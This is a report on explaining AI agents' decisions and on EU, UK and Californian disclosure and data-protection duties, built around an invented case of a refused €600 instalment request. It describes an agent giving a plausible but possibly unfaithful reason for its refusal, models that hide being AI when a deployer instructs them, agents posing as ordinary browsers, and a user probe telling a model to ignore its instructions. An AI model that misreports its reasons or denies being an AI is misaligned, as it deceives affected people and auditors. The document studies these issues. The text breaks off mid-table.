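# Explaining AI agents' decisions to users and auditors

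## What is an agent's decision, and what would explain it?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as web search, databases, email or payment. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The model needs tools to do anything other than write. The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, lists coding, travel booking, data entry and customer service among the present and near-term uses of agents. It also describes early recruitment agents that could filter applicants and hold first interviews by chat.

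Explaining an agent's decision means telling somebody why the agent acted as it did. Research on the problem grew out of explainable AI, a field whose name goes back to a 2016 call for proposals by the US defence research agency DARPA (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, 2026). Most of the field's methods deal with programs that, unlike agents, turn one set of inputs into one output, such as a credit score.

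### A language model in a loop

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The agent's software first assembles a prompt, the text given to the model, from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the setting and the user's request. The model then writes either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that opens a file. If it writes a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final message, which may come after hundreds of tool calls.

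At every pass, the model reads the history of the run so far, and anything in that history can affect what it does next. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted. Late in a long task, the model may therefore be working from a condensed account of its earlier steps.

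Many models also use extra computing power to write out intermediate reasoning before they act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links this technique to marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. In Codex, the customer's software receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can read, so the customer can't use the full reasoning to explain the agent's decision.

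### A refused request for €600

The following case is invented. A retailer uses an agent to handle requests to pay by instalments. The retailer's credit manager wrote the agent's instructions, and an AI company supplies the model. A customer asks to pay €600 in instalments, and the agent takes these steps:

1. It reads the application form.
2. It queries a credit agency and receives a score.
3. It searches the customer's order history.
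4. It reads a free-text note in the customer's file, where an employee once typed "argued about a late fee, be careful".
5. It writes its reasoning, which cites a weak credit score and leaves out the note.
6. It refuses the request.
7. It emails the applicant and gives the credit score as the reason.

No employee sees the request before the email goes out.

The agent made several choices in this run besides the obvious one at step 6, including whether to open the customer's file and how far back to search the orders. If it had skipped the note, the model's input would have been different at the point of refusal. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) formally contrasts agents with conventional predictors. A conventional predictor computes y = f(x), one output from one input, and an explanation concerns that single step. An agent produces a trajectory, (s₀, a₀, o₀,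 s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where s is the agent's internal state, a is an action and o is what the agent observes in return, and success or failure is a property of the whole sequence.

They also tested whether the older methods carry over to agents. Attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output, gave stable rankings on an ordinary classification task, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On two sets of agent tasks, the same methods could identify which kinds of behaviour tended to accompany success across many runs, but they could not reliably show which rule the agent had broken in a particular failed run. Checking each log against a list of rules did show this. It also showed that a common fault, inconsistent tracking of the task's state, was 2.7 times as prevalent in failed runs as in successful ones. A language model did the checking, so the figures include any mistakes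 it made. Still, the result is what one would expect if faults build up over several steps.

The model itself is the other obstacle. Tajouri and colleagues give a small credit model that makes a useful comparison:

score = 0.5 × recent defaults − 0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history

The lender refuses the loan if the score exceeds a threshold. Anyone can read this as a rule: defaults count against the applicant, income counts in the applicant's favour, and the numbers give the weight of each. A large language model, by contrast, contains billions of numbers, called parameters, that nobody chose individually. Training adjusted them gradually until the model became good at predicting text. No parameter is labelled "income", and the effect of each depends on the other parameters and on the input text. That text is converted into a long series of numbers, which pass through many layers of arithmetic.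 Górski notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) that the number of layers and their nonlinear steps make it hard to follow how such networks work.

An engineer who searched the model's parameters for a rule like "refuse below 550" would not find one. Researchers can identify parts of the computation, but nobody can yet trace all of it from application form to refusal. People call such a system a black box because anyone can observe its inputs and outputs, but the steps between them are not readable as reasons.

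### Four questions in one "why"

An applicant who asks "why did it refuse me?" may be asking any of these:

- What happened? Which records did the agent open, what came back, and what did it send?
- Which information made the difference? Would the agent have agreed if the note had been missing, or the score higher?
- What did the model compute? Through what internal steps did the text of the prompt become a refusal?
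- Was the decision justified? Do the retailer's credit policy and the law support it?

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. A perfect log would prove that the agent read the note but not that the note affected the decision, since the model might have refused anyway. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) makes the general point that a trace, the time-ordered record of a run, captures what each step did but not what the step relied on.

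To find out whether the note mattered, someone has to rerun the case without it more than once, because the same prompt can produce different outputs. If the agent now agrees to the instalments, the retailer has learned that the note made the difference, but not how the model used it. The model may have treated the argument over a late fee as a sign of money trouble, or reacted to the words "be careful". Removing the note would change the outcome in either case.

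The rerun also wouldn't settle whether the refusal was right. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an outcome from what supports it. They point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. For example, if the employee had typed the note into the wrong customer's file, it could still have caused the refusal without supporting it. Conversely, if the applicant's score was below the retailer's minimum, the policy supported the refusal even though the model refused because of the note.

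Even a complete account of the arithmetic would not settle whether a decision was justified. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone or something reached a decision, from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. Górski gives the example of an applicant who learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. That may be accurate, but it does not justify the decision, and if anything it gives the applicant a reason to complain. EU consumer credit rules call for relevant and accurate information on a borrower's finances, and arithmetic cannot show that a remark about an argument meets that standard.

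Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve "justification" for the wider question of whether an institution should use a model at all for the whole population it decides about. The retailer faces that question too, but a good answer to it, such as a strong record of accuracy over ten thousand customers, would not show whether this applicant's refusal was sound.

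The records of the €600 case differ in how far they help with each question.

| Record | What happened? | What made the difference? | What did the model compute? | Was it justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | Yes: what the applicant declared | Only with a rerun that changes an entry | No | In part: facts to hold against the credit policy |
| Credit agency query and reply | Yes: the score the agent received | Only with a rerun that changes the score | No | In part, provided the score is accurate |
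| Order history search | Yes: which orders the agent saw | Only with a rerun that changes the orders | No | In part, if past orders are relevant to credit |
| Free-text note | Yes: the words the agent read | Only with a rerun that removes the note | No | In part: whether such a remark may count |
| Written reasoning | Yes: what the model wrote before refusing | A lead to test, not an answer | No | In part: reasons that a person can assess |
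| Refusal and email | Yes: the outcome and the stated reason | No | No | In part: whether the stated reason would suffice |

The column on the model's computation is empty because none of these records contains it, and getting it would require access to the model itself. No entry in the last column goes beyond "in part" because judging whether a decision was justified also requires the retailer's policy and the law, which are outside the run. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) makes the same distinctions in its standard for decision records. A good record must be true and must allow a reader to challenge the decision, but the decision may still be wrong. A false record can pass every automatic check of its form.

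### Plausible and faithful

The agent cites the credit score as its reason in both its written reasoning and its email. Whether to believe this explanation depends on a distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. It can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

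People also give plausible explanations that don't reflect what caused their decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of what influenced their own responses. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by about four to one, according to a later summary, *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, and nobody gave position as the reason. A shopper who said the weave felt finer would have given a plausible but unfaithful explanation without lying. Philosophers still argue over the study, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the common reading that it shows introspection about decisions is untrustworthy. The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations requires only the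 narrower point that a sincere and sensible answer can miss the cause.

The retailer's email is plausible, since lenders often refuse people over credit scores. If the note caused the refusal, the email is also unfaithful, but the applicant can't tell that by reading it. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect measures instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions from these measures can vary between tasks and models.

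An explanation can be faithful to an agent's log without showing what caused the agent's decision. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built a system that turns the log into a readable account and ties each statement to a log entry. They call the result trace-faithful, and they do not try to judge whether the agent's final answer was correct. In the €600 case, such an account could correctly state that the agent read the note and then refused, without showing whether the note led to the refusal.

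Courts have a similar worry about human officials. Brandes recounts that US courts judge a public agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and treat reasons given later as suspect.

### Who is asking

The instructing user, the person who gives an agent its task, wants an explanation in order to correct the agent. In the €600 case, this is the credit manager. She needs to know which step went wrong and whether she can change it, perhaps by closing off the free-text notes or rewriting an instruction. A theory of the model's inner workings would be little use to her unless she could use it to work out which of those changes would help.

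The applicant is an affected person, someone whom the agent's action concerns whether or not they ever used the agent. The applicant needs a basis for contesting the refusal. For Huang and Grote, this means enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision. They distinguish this from recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time. An explanation can easily offer recourse without a basis for contesting. For example, "Had your score been 40 points higher, we would have agreed" is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had an input been different. It gives the applicant something to work towards but does not reveal that the credit agency has confused them with someone of the same name. Huang and Grote find counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors of that kind, and they suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of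 their own "what if" questions.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) is more pessimistic. It ranks the grounds on which a person can contest a decision and concludes that explanations of a model, even combined with human intuition, support only the weaker ones. To contest a decision on the stronger grounds, a person must hold the decision-maker to its own ethical principles or to the risk of error it has accepted, which requires other evidence. In any case, the applicant has to find the mistake with only the form they filled in and the email, unless the law requires the retailer to disclose more.

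An auditor, meaning anyone outside the team running the agent who checks its conduct, wants to assign responsibility. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. An auditor must establish what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Suppose the log includes the database query and the email, but not the policy check that blocked an earlier draft or the person's approval of the second attempt. The auditor then cannot tell an ordinary run from one that bypassed the check.

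Responsibility for the €600 refusal could lie with the employee who typed the note, the manager who gave the agent access to it, the credit agency or the company that supplied the model. Finding out who was responsible may take what the ICO calls an intensive investigation of logs, which can fail because of a single missing field. If the retailer kept no copy of the instructions in force that day, an auditor could not tell whether the agent ignored a ban on using staff notes or nobody had issued one.

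## What must people be told when they deal with an agent?

The email that refused the €600 request gave the applicant a reason, but suppose it was signed "Your Customer Credit Team" and nothing in it showed that an AI agent had written and sent it. In the European Union, such an email has probably been unlawful since 2 August 2026, when Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, began to apply. Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly learn that they are dealing with an AI.

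Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026). The Commission wrote them to help authorities enforce the article and companies comply with it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means.

### Who owes the notice

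The duty applies when four conditions hold together:

1. The system is an AI system. A traditional out-of-office reply is not.
2. The provider intends it to interact with people, which means that each side can respond to the other. A single exchange is enough, and the AI may be the one to start it. A spam filter doesn't qualify.
3. The interaction is direct. If an employee drafts a reply with an AI tool and then sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee.
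4. There is a natural person, a human being, on the other side.

The retailer's agent seems to meet all four. The applicant submits a form, and the agent answers with a message that depends on the form, without a person in between. If an employee had properly reviewed the email and sent it, Article 50(1) would not apply. An employee's ability to step in isn't enough, because the Commission warns against using the mere possibility of human review to get around the duty.

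So the duty depends on who conducts the conversation, not on who makes the decision. If the agent refused the request and an employee then wrote the email, the applicant would get no notice under Article 50(1). Other rules cover that situation, including a separate duty to tell people when a high-risk AI system helps make decisions about them.

The duty falls on the provider, which is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. In the €600 case, if the retailer bought a finished agent and uses it as supplied, the seller is the provider. If the retailer had its own developers build the agent on the AI company's model, the retailer is both the provider and the deployer, which is the body that uses the system professionally. A company that supplies only the model has no duty under Article 50(1), though the Commission encourages model makers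 to build in ways of identifying the AI. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if they sell their systems in the EU, and generally also if people use the output there.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office handles some cases, mainly those where the same company provides both the model and the system built on it. Agents already on the market got no grace period for this duty.

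### What an agent has to disclose

According to the European Commission's guidelines, Article 50(1) covers agents that can interact with the person instructing them or with anyone else while carrying out a task, such as making bookings, handling correspondence or negotiating contracts. These agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. An agent that writes to a restaurant might begin, "I am an AI agent, and I'd like to book a table for Maria Novak."

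The Commission justifies the second item by saying that people need to know who authorized the agent and who answers for what it does. That seems sensible, but the item goes further than Article 50(1), which mentions only the fact of interacting with an AI. A provider could argue in court that the Commission has added a duty the legislature did not enact. Some instructing users may also dislike it, if they'd rather not give their name to every hotel their agent asks for a price.

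A provider often can't know in advance whether an agent will meet people or software. If a company sends an agent to collect quotes from ten suppliers, some of the sales addresses may lead to a person and others to software, and the agent can't tell which. The Commission therefore says the provider must design and instruct the agent to identify itself by default wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person, including a person who acts for a company.

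The agent must also tell the user who instructed it that they are dealing with an AI, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation. A user who asked the agent for a hotel room an hour ago may not realise, when a payment request appears, that no person has looked at the booking. The Commission also applies this duty when the agent relies on the output of other AI systems. If the hotel's own agent quoted the price, the user should learn that before paying.

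### What counts as notice

Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, and to be given no later than the first interaction. The provider can choose the form. The European Commission's examples are a chatbot that opens by stating that it is an AI, an email from an agent with an AI label at the top, and a voice assistant that identifies itself as an AI at the start of the call. The Commission also suggests credentials that the other side can verify. For example, the EU's planned digital wallets could hold an electronic attestation of who an agent is and what it may do.

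Several familiar devices are not enough by themselves:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions, or in the product's documentation
- metadata or a watermark that the person can't perceive during the interaction
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", or a human-like figure that may mislead
- a general line such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a purely technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models)
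- on the telephone, a tone without words

A chat window headed "Sophie, your shopping assistant", with a photograph of a smiling woman, would therefore fail. People have long used "assistant" for human staff, and the photograph makes customers more likely to take Sophie for a person. A watermark in Sophie's messages wouldn't fix this, because customers wouldn't see it. Watermarks may help a provider meet a different duty, under Article 50(2), to mark generated content so that software can detect it.

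The first interaction means the first one for each person, so a colleague who takes over an email exchange with an agent needs a notice as well. The provider has to adapt the notice's wording and format for children, elderly people or people with disabilities if they are likely to interact with the system.

One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders where the risks are greater: with vulnerable people, in long emotional conversations such as those with AI companions, and in areas where a misunderstanding could have serious consequences, such as financial advice, insurance, health and complaints handling. Reminders are also likely to be necessary where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them. An agent must always disclose what it is when someone asks or seems confused about it.

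For the €600 refusal, a line at the top of the message would probably be enough: "An AI agent wrote and sent this message on behalf of the retailer." If the applicant replied to protest, the exchange would become complaints handling, and the agent should repeat the notice.

### Obvious cases

A provider need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. This standard comes from EU consumer law. To apply it, a provider first works out who is likely to meet the system, including people outside the target group, and then asks what an average member of that audience would notice. The European Commission wants the exception limited to cases that leave almost no doubt. People who have heard of chatbots may still fail to recognise one, so widespread awareness of chatbots isn't enough. There is also an exception for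 systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

A coding assistant can qualify for the exception. The Commission's example is one available only to professional developers, who have no reason to expect a human and can easily see that the suggestions come from a machine. Because the example depends on this restricted audience, a provider can't safely rely on the exception if anyone can sign up, including teenagers writing their first program. The exception also doesn't cover every interaction an agent has. If a coding agent writes to the volunteer who maintains a piece of public software, that person did not choose to use it and may well take it for a human.

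A helpdesk bot on a public website doesn't qualify, because customers may think a human wrote the replies. The same software inside a company might qualify if it serves only trained staff who know they are using an AI.

The agent that emails a stranger is the easiest of these cases. People expect emails to come from other people, and a competent model's text doesn't show that a machine wrote it. The recipient also knows nothing about the sender's tools. It's hard to see how a provider could show that the recipient had almost no doubt they were dealing with an AI, so the agent has to identify itself.

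### Traffic between machines

Much of what an agent does involves no other person, such as querying an airline's fare database or exchanging messages with a hotel's booking agent. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the disclosure duty doesn't cover systems that work only in the background or communicate only with other machines. The duty does apply if any of the messages is likely to reach a person. A provider also can't avoid it by splitting the work among agents, because the guidelines cover arrangements in which one agent directs others and one of those talks to people.

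An agent can browse a shop's website and fill a basket without dealing with an employee, but the shop may still have good reasons to want to know that a machine is visiting. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public documents on 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that only 7 publish stable technical identifiers that websites can use to recognise them. Another 6 present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, so their visits look like a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so a website can check each signature against a published key and confirm where the request came from.

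Amazon threatened legal action over Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant. Article 50(1) does not help Amazon, because it protects people rather than web servers.

### State laws in the United States

California has two disclosure laws in force that could apply to AI systems, and both are narrower than the EU's.

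The older law, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. It applies only if the bot's user also aims to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. In effect, disclosure is a defence for people who might otherwise be accused of fraud, and an honest business need not disclose its bot. The section sets no penalty. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

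The newer law covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the operator, whatever its intent, to give a clear and conspicuous notice if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot isn't human and give a reminder at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's operations, so it doesn't cover most agents that companies use.

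The legislature has since changed the rules for minors. An act signed in September deletes the three-hour reminder and the other duties towards known minors, according to the copy on the bill tracker GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, operators must instead remind children "periodically" during long conversations. Most California acts take effect on 1 January of the following year. If this one does, neither reminder rule will apply for six months, though the general notice will remain.

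A third law comes closer to what the EU requires. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces an act on customer service chatbots that the governor signed on 28 September 2026 and should take effect in January 2027. The act forbids businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from passing off such a chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, they must give notice in the medium of the conversation, so a company couldn't put the notice for a telephone bot on its website. They must also let customers ask for a human, and make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or book an appointment within one business day.

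| Law | Who must disclose | When | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider | By the first direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California bot law | Anyone using a bot to deceive for a sale or a vote | Disclosure protects the user of the bot from liability | None in section 17941 |
| California companion chatbot law | Operator of the platform | If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Private suit for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
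| California customer service law (from 2027) | Business with revenue above $500 million | If a reasonable person is likely to take the chatbot for a human | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation; public prosecutors only |

If the applicant for the €600 lived in California, neither of the laws now in force would require the retailer to disclose that an agent wrote the refusal. The retailer wasn't using deception to sell anything, and its agent isn't a companion chatbot. From January, the third law might apply if the retailer is large enough and a court would treat an agent that sends such emails as a customer service chatbot.

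### Do agents identify themselves?

In the best survey of practice so far, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure, to users or to third parties, for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. Enterprise platforms, where companies set up agents for their own business, generally leave it to the customer to inform people. In the EU, the platform may still be responsible. If the customer uses an agent as supplied, the platform is its provider and must build in the disclosure, but if the customer develops its own agent on the platform and runs it under its own name, the customer may well be the provider.

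The survey covers public documents up to 31 December 2025, seven months before Article 50 applied. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved, so an agent with no documented disclosure might still disclose. The survey is a useful baseline, but it can't show how many providers comply today.

Other researchers have tested how models, rather than finished agents, behave in simulated conversations. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute built *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether a model admits to being an AI when asked. They first surveyed 503 people in the UK, of whom 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. They then gave 784 people from 49 countries a scenario, such as a chat with a bank, and asked what they would write or say to find out whether they were dealing with an AI.

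Only 31% of the responses were direct questions such as "Are you a bot?" Another 18% were personal questions ("Are you married?"), and 11% asked for something an AI might be unable to do, such as a video call. A few people tried to trick the system, for example by telling it to ignore its instructions and give a pancake recipe. In 37% of cases, the response did not openly probe for an AI.

The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models, each playing a role such as a customer service agent. The rate of clear disclosure ranged from 8% to 92% among the text models and from 10% to 57% among the speech models. Among OpenAI's text models, GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 86%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model (26% against 18% in text, and 37% against 10% in speech). An evaluator who tries only a few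 phrasings could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

A deployer's instructions had a larger effect still. When *RealityTest* added one sentence, "Never say you are AI," to the instructions of the best-performing models, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6, which disclosed in close to 90% of cases without a role, dropped below 5%.

*Disclosure By Design*, an earlier study by Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), suggests that a deployer can cause the problem without meaning to. The researchers tested six text models with 20 questions about identity and 35 sets of instructions. Just giving the model a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut disclosure from almost 100% to under 50% in most of the models. When the instructions explicitly ordered the models to conceal that they were AI, disclosure fell below 1.5% in every model. Even when the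 researchers added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to those orders, disclosure stayed below 25%.

The Commission demands that a system disclose its nature whenever someone asks, and even a model that does so 92% of the time falls short of that. The tests don't show that any product breaks the law, because a product can carry a label that the bare model lacks. But they suggest that a provider can't rely on the model alone to make the disclosure when its customers write the instructions.

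Gausen and colleagues instead want developers to train disclosure into the model, because a company that embeds the model in its own website or telephone line can leave the label out, and a fraudster certainly will. That is true, but a fraudster can currently also stop the model from disclosing that it is an AI with a one-sentence instruction. For a provider that wants to comply, a notice that the agent's software automatically adds to the first message of every conversation looks more dependable, with the model's own answer as a second safeguard.

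### Notices that nobody reads

Both studies measured only the models' answers, so they don't show what people do with them. The Commission says it wants people to make informed decisions, avoid relying too heavily on AI and adjust their trust. A notice can help with this only if people take it in, and a well-known objection is that people who see the same banner every day stop noticing it, as with cookie notices.

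Gausen and colleagues make this case against labels in particular. A label's effect depends on its placement and can fade as people get used to it. They reproduce the notices on two popular services, Claude and Character.AI, both in small type, and suggest that the design may be deliberate, since it meets the formal requirement without disturbing anyone. They propose disclosure when someone asks instead, which gives people the information when they want it and doesn't interrupt role-play for those who enjoy it.

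The European Commission acknowledges this problem, which it calls "banner blindness", and responds mainly by asking for fewer and better notices. It says disclosures should be proportionate to the context, so one prominent notice is normally enough, with reminders in riskier settings. It also recommends standard symbols, which are easier to recognise, and combines the opening notice with a duty to answer truthfully on request.

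That is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves providers to decide how often reminders appear. California's three-hour rule was at least easy to check, but a child could talk to a chatbot for nearly three hours before the first reminder. Its replacement, "periodically", is as open-ended as the Commission's wording. The problem is harder for agents because a long task can involve hundreds of steps. If the agent announced itself at every step, users would soon click through the notices without reading them, even when authorising a payment. Tying the notice to authorisation, reporting and validation limits how often it appears, if the provider picks those moments well.

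Disclosure on request can't replace the opening notice, because it protects only people who think to ask. Most participants in *RealityTest* did not ask directly whether they were talking to an AI, even though they had been told to find out. Someone who receives a polite refusal from "Your Customer Credit Team" has no such instruction and may have no reason to wonder whether an AI sent it.

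## What must people be told about the data an agent uses?

If the refusal email had opened with "An AI agent wrote and sent this message", the applicant for the €600 would have known that a machine was involved, but not that it had read an old note in their file. The duty to tell them about the note comes from data protection law, specifically the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR, which is nearly the same on this point.

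Both laws place the duty on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 13 applies to data that the controller collects from the person, such as the answers on a form. Article 14 applies to data from anywhere else, such as a credit score.

### What the notice contains and when it is due

Under either article, the controller must tell the person:

- who the controller is and how to contact it
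- the purposes of the processing and its legal basis
- the recipients of the data, or the categories of recipients, and any transfer to a country outside the EU or the UK
- how long it will keep the data or, if it can't give a period, how it will decide
- the person's rights, such as seeing, correcting and erasing the data, and complaining to a regulator
- whether it makes significant decisions by solely automated means, with some information about their logic (a duty with rules of its own)

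Article 14 adds the categories of data and their source, because a person who didn't supply the data may know neither.

A controller that collects data from the person must give the notice at the moment of collection. If it obtains the data elsewhere, it must give the notice within a reasonable period, and at most one month after obtaining them. But if it uses the data to communicate with the person, the notice is due no later than the first message, and if it plans to pass the data on, no later than the first disclosure. Because the retailer's email quoted the credit score, the retailer probably had only minutes to give the notice.

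A controller does not have to repeat what the person already knows. Article 14 also makes an exception where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose must tell the person before it starts.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU, has told controllers that openness afterwards cannot make up for failing to give notice before processing, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. It cites Article 14 as well as Article 13. Taken literally, this would leave little of the one month that Article 14 allows for giving notice.

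### Why agents strain the duty

A data controller can easily write a notice describing the data it will use if it knows this in advance, as a lender with a three-input credit model does. The National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) asks how a controller can write one when it can't necessarily know what an agent will collect, use or pass on.

The ICO took up the problem in a January 2026 report on agents, which isn't formal guidance. In the *Next steps* chapter, the ICO calls the report early-stage thinking and asks readers not to treat it as a statement of what it expects from companies. The ICO did set out some current expectations in October, when it asked organisations for evidence on agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), covers much of the same ground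 in more detail.

One difficulty is that agents choose some of their sources during the run. In the €600 case, the agent decided to open the customer's file. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO recognises that sources and recipients can change every time an agent runs, and questions whether one general explanation beforehand is enough.

Agents also pick up data about bystanders. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Anyone who downloads the list, human or agent, processes the details of every guest, which they could avoid by asking the organiser about that one employee. The retailer's agent would have the same problem if the applicant had sent a present to a sister, because the order history would contain her name and address. Article 14 protects the sister too. The ICO's *Data protection and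 privacy risks*, the main chapter of the January report, calls this "invisible processing". People can't exercise rights over data they don't know anyone holds. The retailer could argue that writing to everyone who received a parcel would take disproportionate effort, but it would do better to give the agent the order totals without the delivery addresses.

Memory makes it harder to state a retention period. The AEPD describes a customer service agent that stores past complaints to handle later ones better, and asks whether that memory needs to contain the past customers' personal data. If the retailer's agent worked this way, the argument about the late fee could affect decisions about other customers long after the retailer had deleted the application form. A retention period that covers only the form would then mislead the applicant, and the agent's logs may hold another copy of the argument.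 TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) notes that an agent may also use what it remembers from one task in another, but that this doesn't make the second use compatible with the reason for collecting the data.

An agent can infer personal data that no source gave it. For example, regular orders of glucose test strips suggest that a customer has diabetes. Health is one of the "special categories" of data that the law protects more strictly, which also include religion and political opinions. The ICO warns that an agent may infer such facts and use them in a decision even when they have nothing to do with its purpose. Organisations should check whether their agent could do this. If it could, they must either have a legal ground for it and tell people about the possibility, or restrict the agent technically. According to Mondaq's *Turkish DPA Publishes New Guidance On “Agentic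 AI”*, the Turkish authority also says that asking which personal data go into a system isn't enough, because the system may create more by combining them. Few retailers would want to tell customers that they may infer their state of health from their orders, so restricting the agent looks like the better choice.

People must also be told about the recipients of their data. Each tool call can send data out of the company, and the AEPD points out that the user and the controller may both fail to notice, because these calls are not part of the agent's final answer. If the agent searched the web to check the applicant's employer, it might send the applicant's name to a search company. If it handed part of the work to another company's agent, that agent might call further tools. The Turkish authority accepts that when several agents are involved, controllers may not always be able to determine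 which data the agents accessed at which stage. A controller in that position can't give an accurate account of the recipients either.

One of the ICO's key findings is that the seriousness of these difficulties depends a great deal on how the organisation sets up the agent. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* suggests that an organisation can decide which sources an agent may open and with what permissions. The AEPD adds that if an agent replaces an office worker and consults the same services, it processes the same data as the worker did. The retailer's agent has four sources (the form, the credit agency, the order history and the customer file), so a notice can list them all. A company that chooses to give its agent access to the open web and all the company's email could not write such a list.

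Companies don't seem to have solved this yet. The Irish authority has dealt with five of them over the launch of agents in the EU, and ITPro reports that the authority still sees a lack of clarity about how the AI processes personal data.

### Who has to give the notice

The €600 case involves a retailer, the supplier of the agent and the company behind the model. Articles 13 and 14 require notice only from a controller, not from a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. Until the companies settle their roles, each can assume that another will inform the applicant.

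The AEPD suggests starting from how the same work would be done without an agent. If the retailer hired an outside firm of clerks to check applications against its credit policy, the firm would be a processor. A supplier that runs the agent for the retailer is also a processor, and a model company that receives the prompt and returns text normally is too. The retailer decided to offer instalments and vet applicants, so it is the controller and must inform them.

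The credit agency is different because it keeps its files for its own purposes. According to the summary of the Spanish position in Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, when an agent consults records that another body holds, the exchange may be between two controllers. If so, the agency must give people its own notice.

These roles can change. If the model company trains its next model on the applicant's form for its own benefit, it becomes a controller for that use. Some developers have told the ICO that they are controllers only for initial development, maintenance and security. The ICO answered in October that organisations should interpret "controller" broadly, and that whoever decides on protocols, permissions and access controls may be deciding the means of processing. A supplier whose agent opens every customer file by default, with no setting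 to prevent it, might therefore be a controller alongside the retailer.

| Company | Usual role | What could change it | Must it inform the applicant? |
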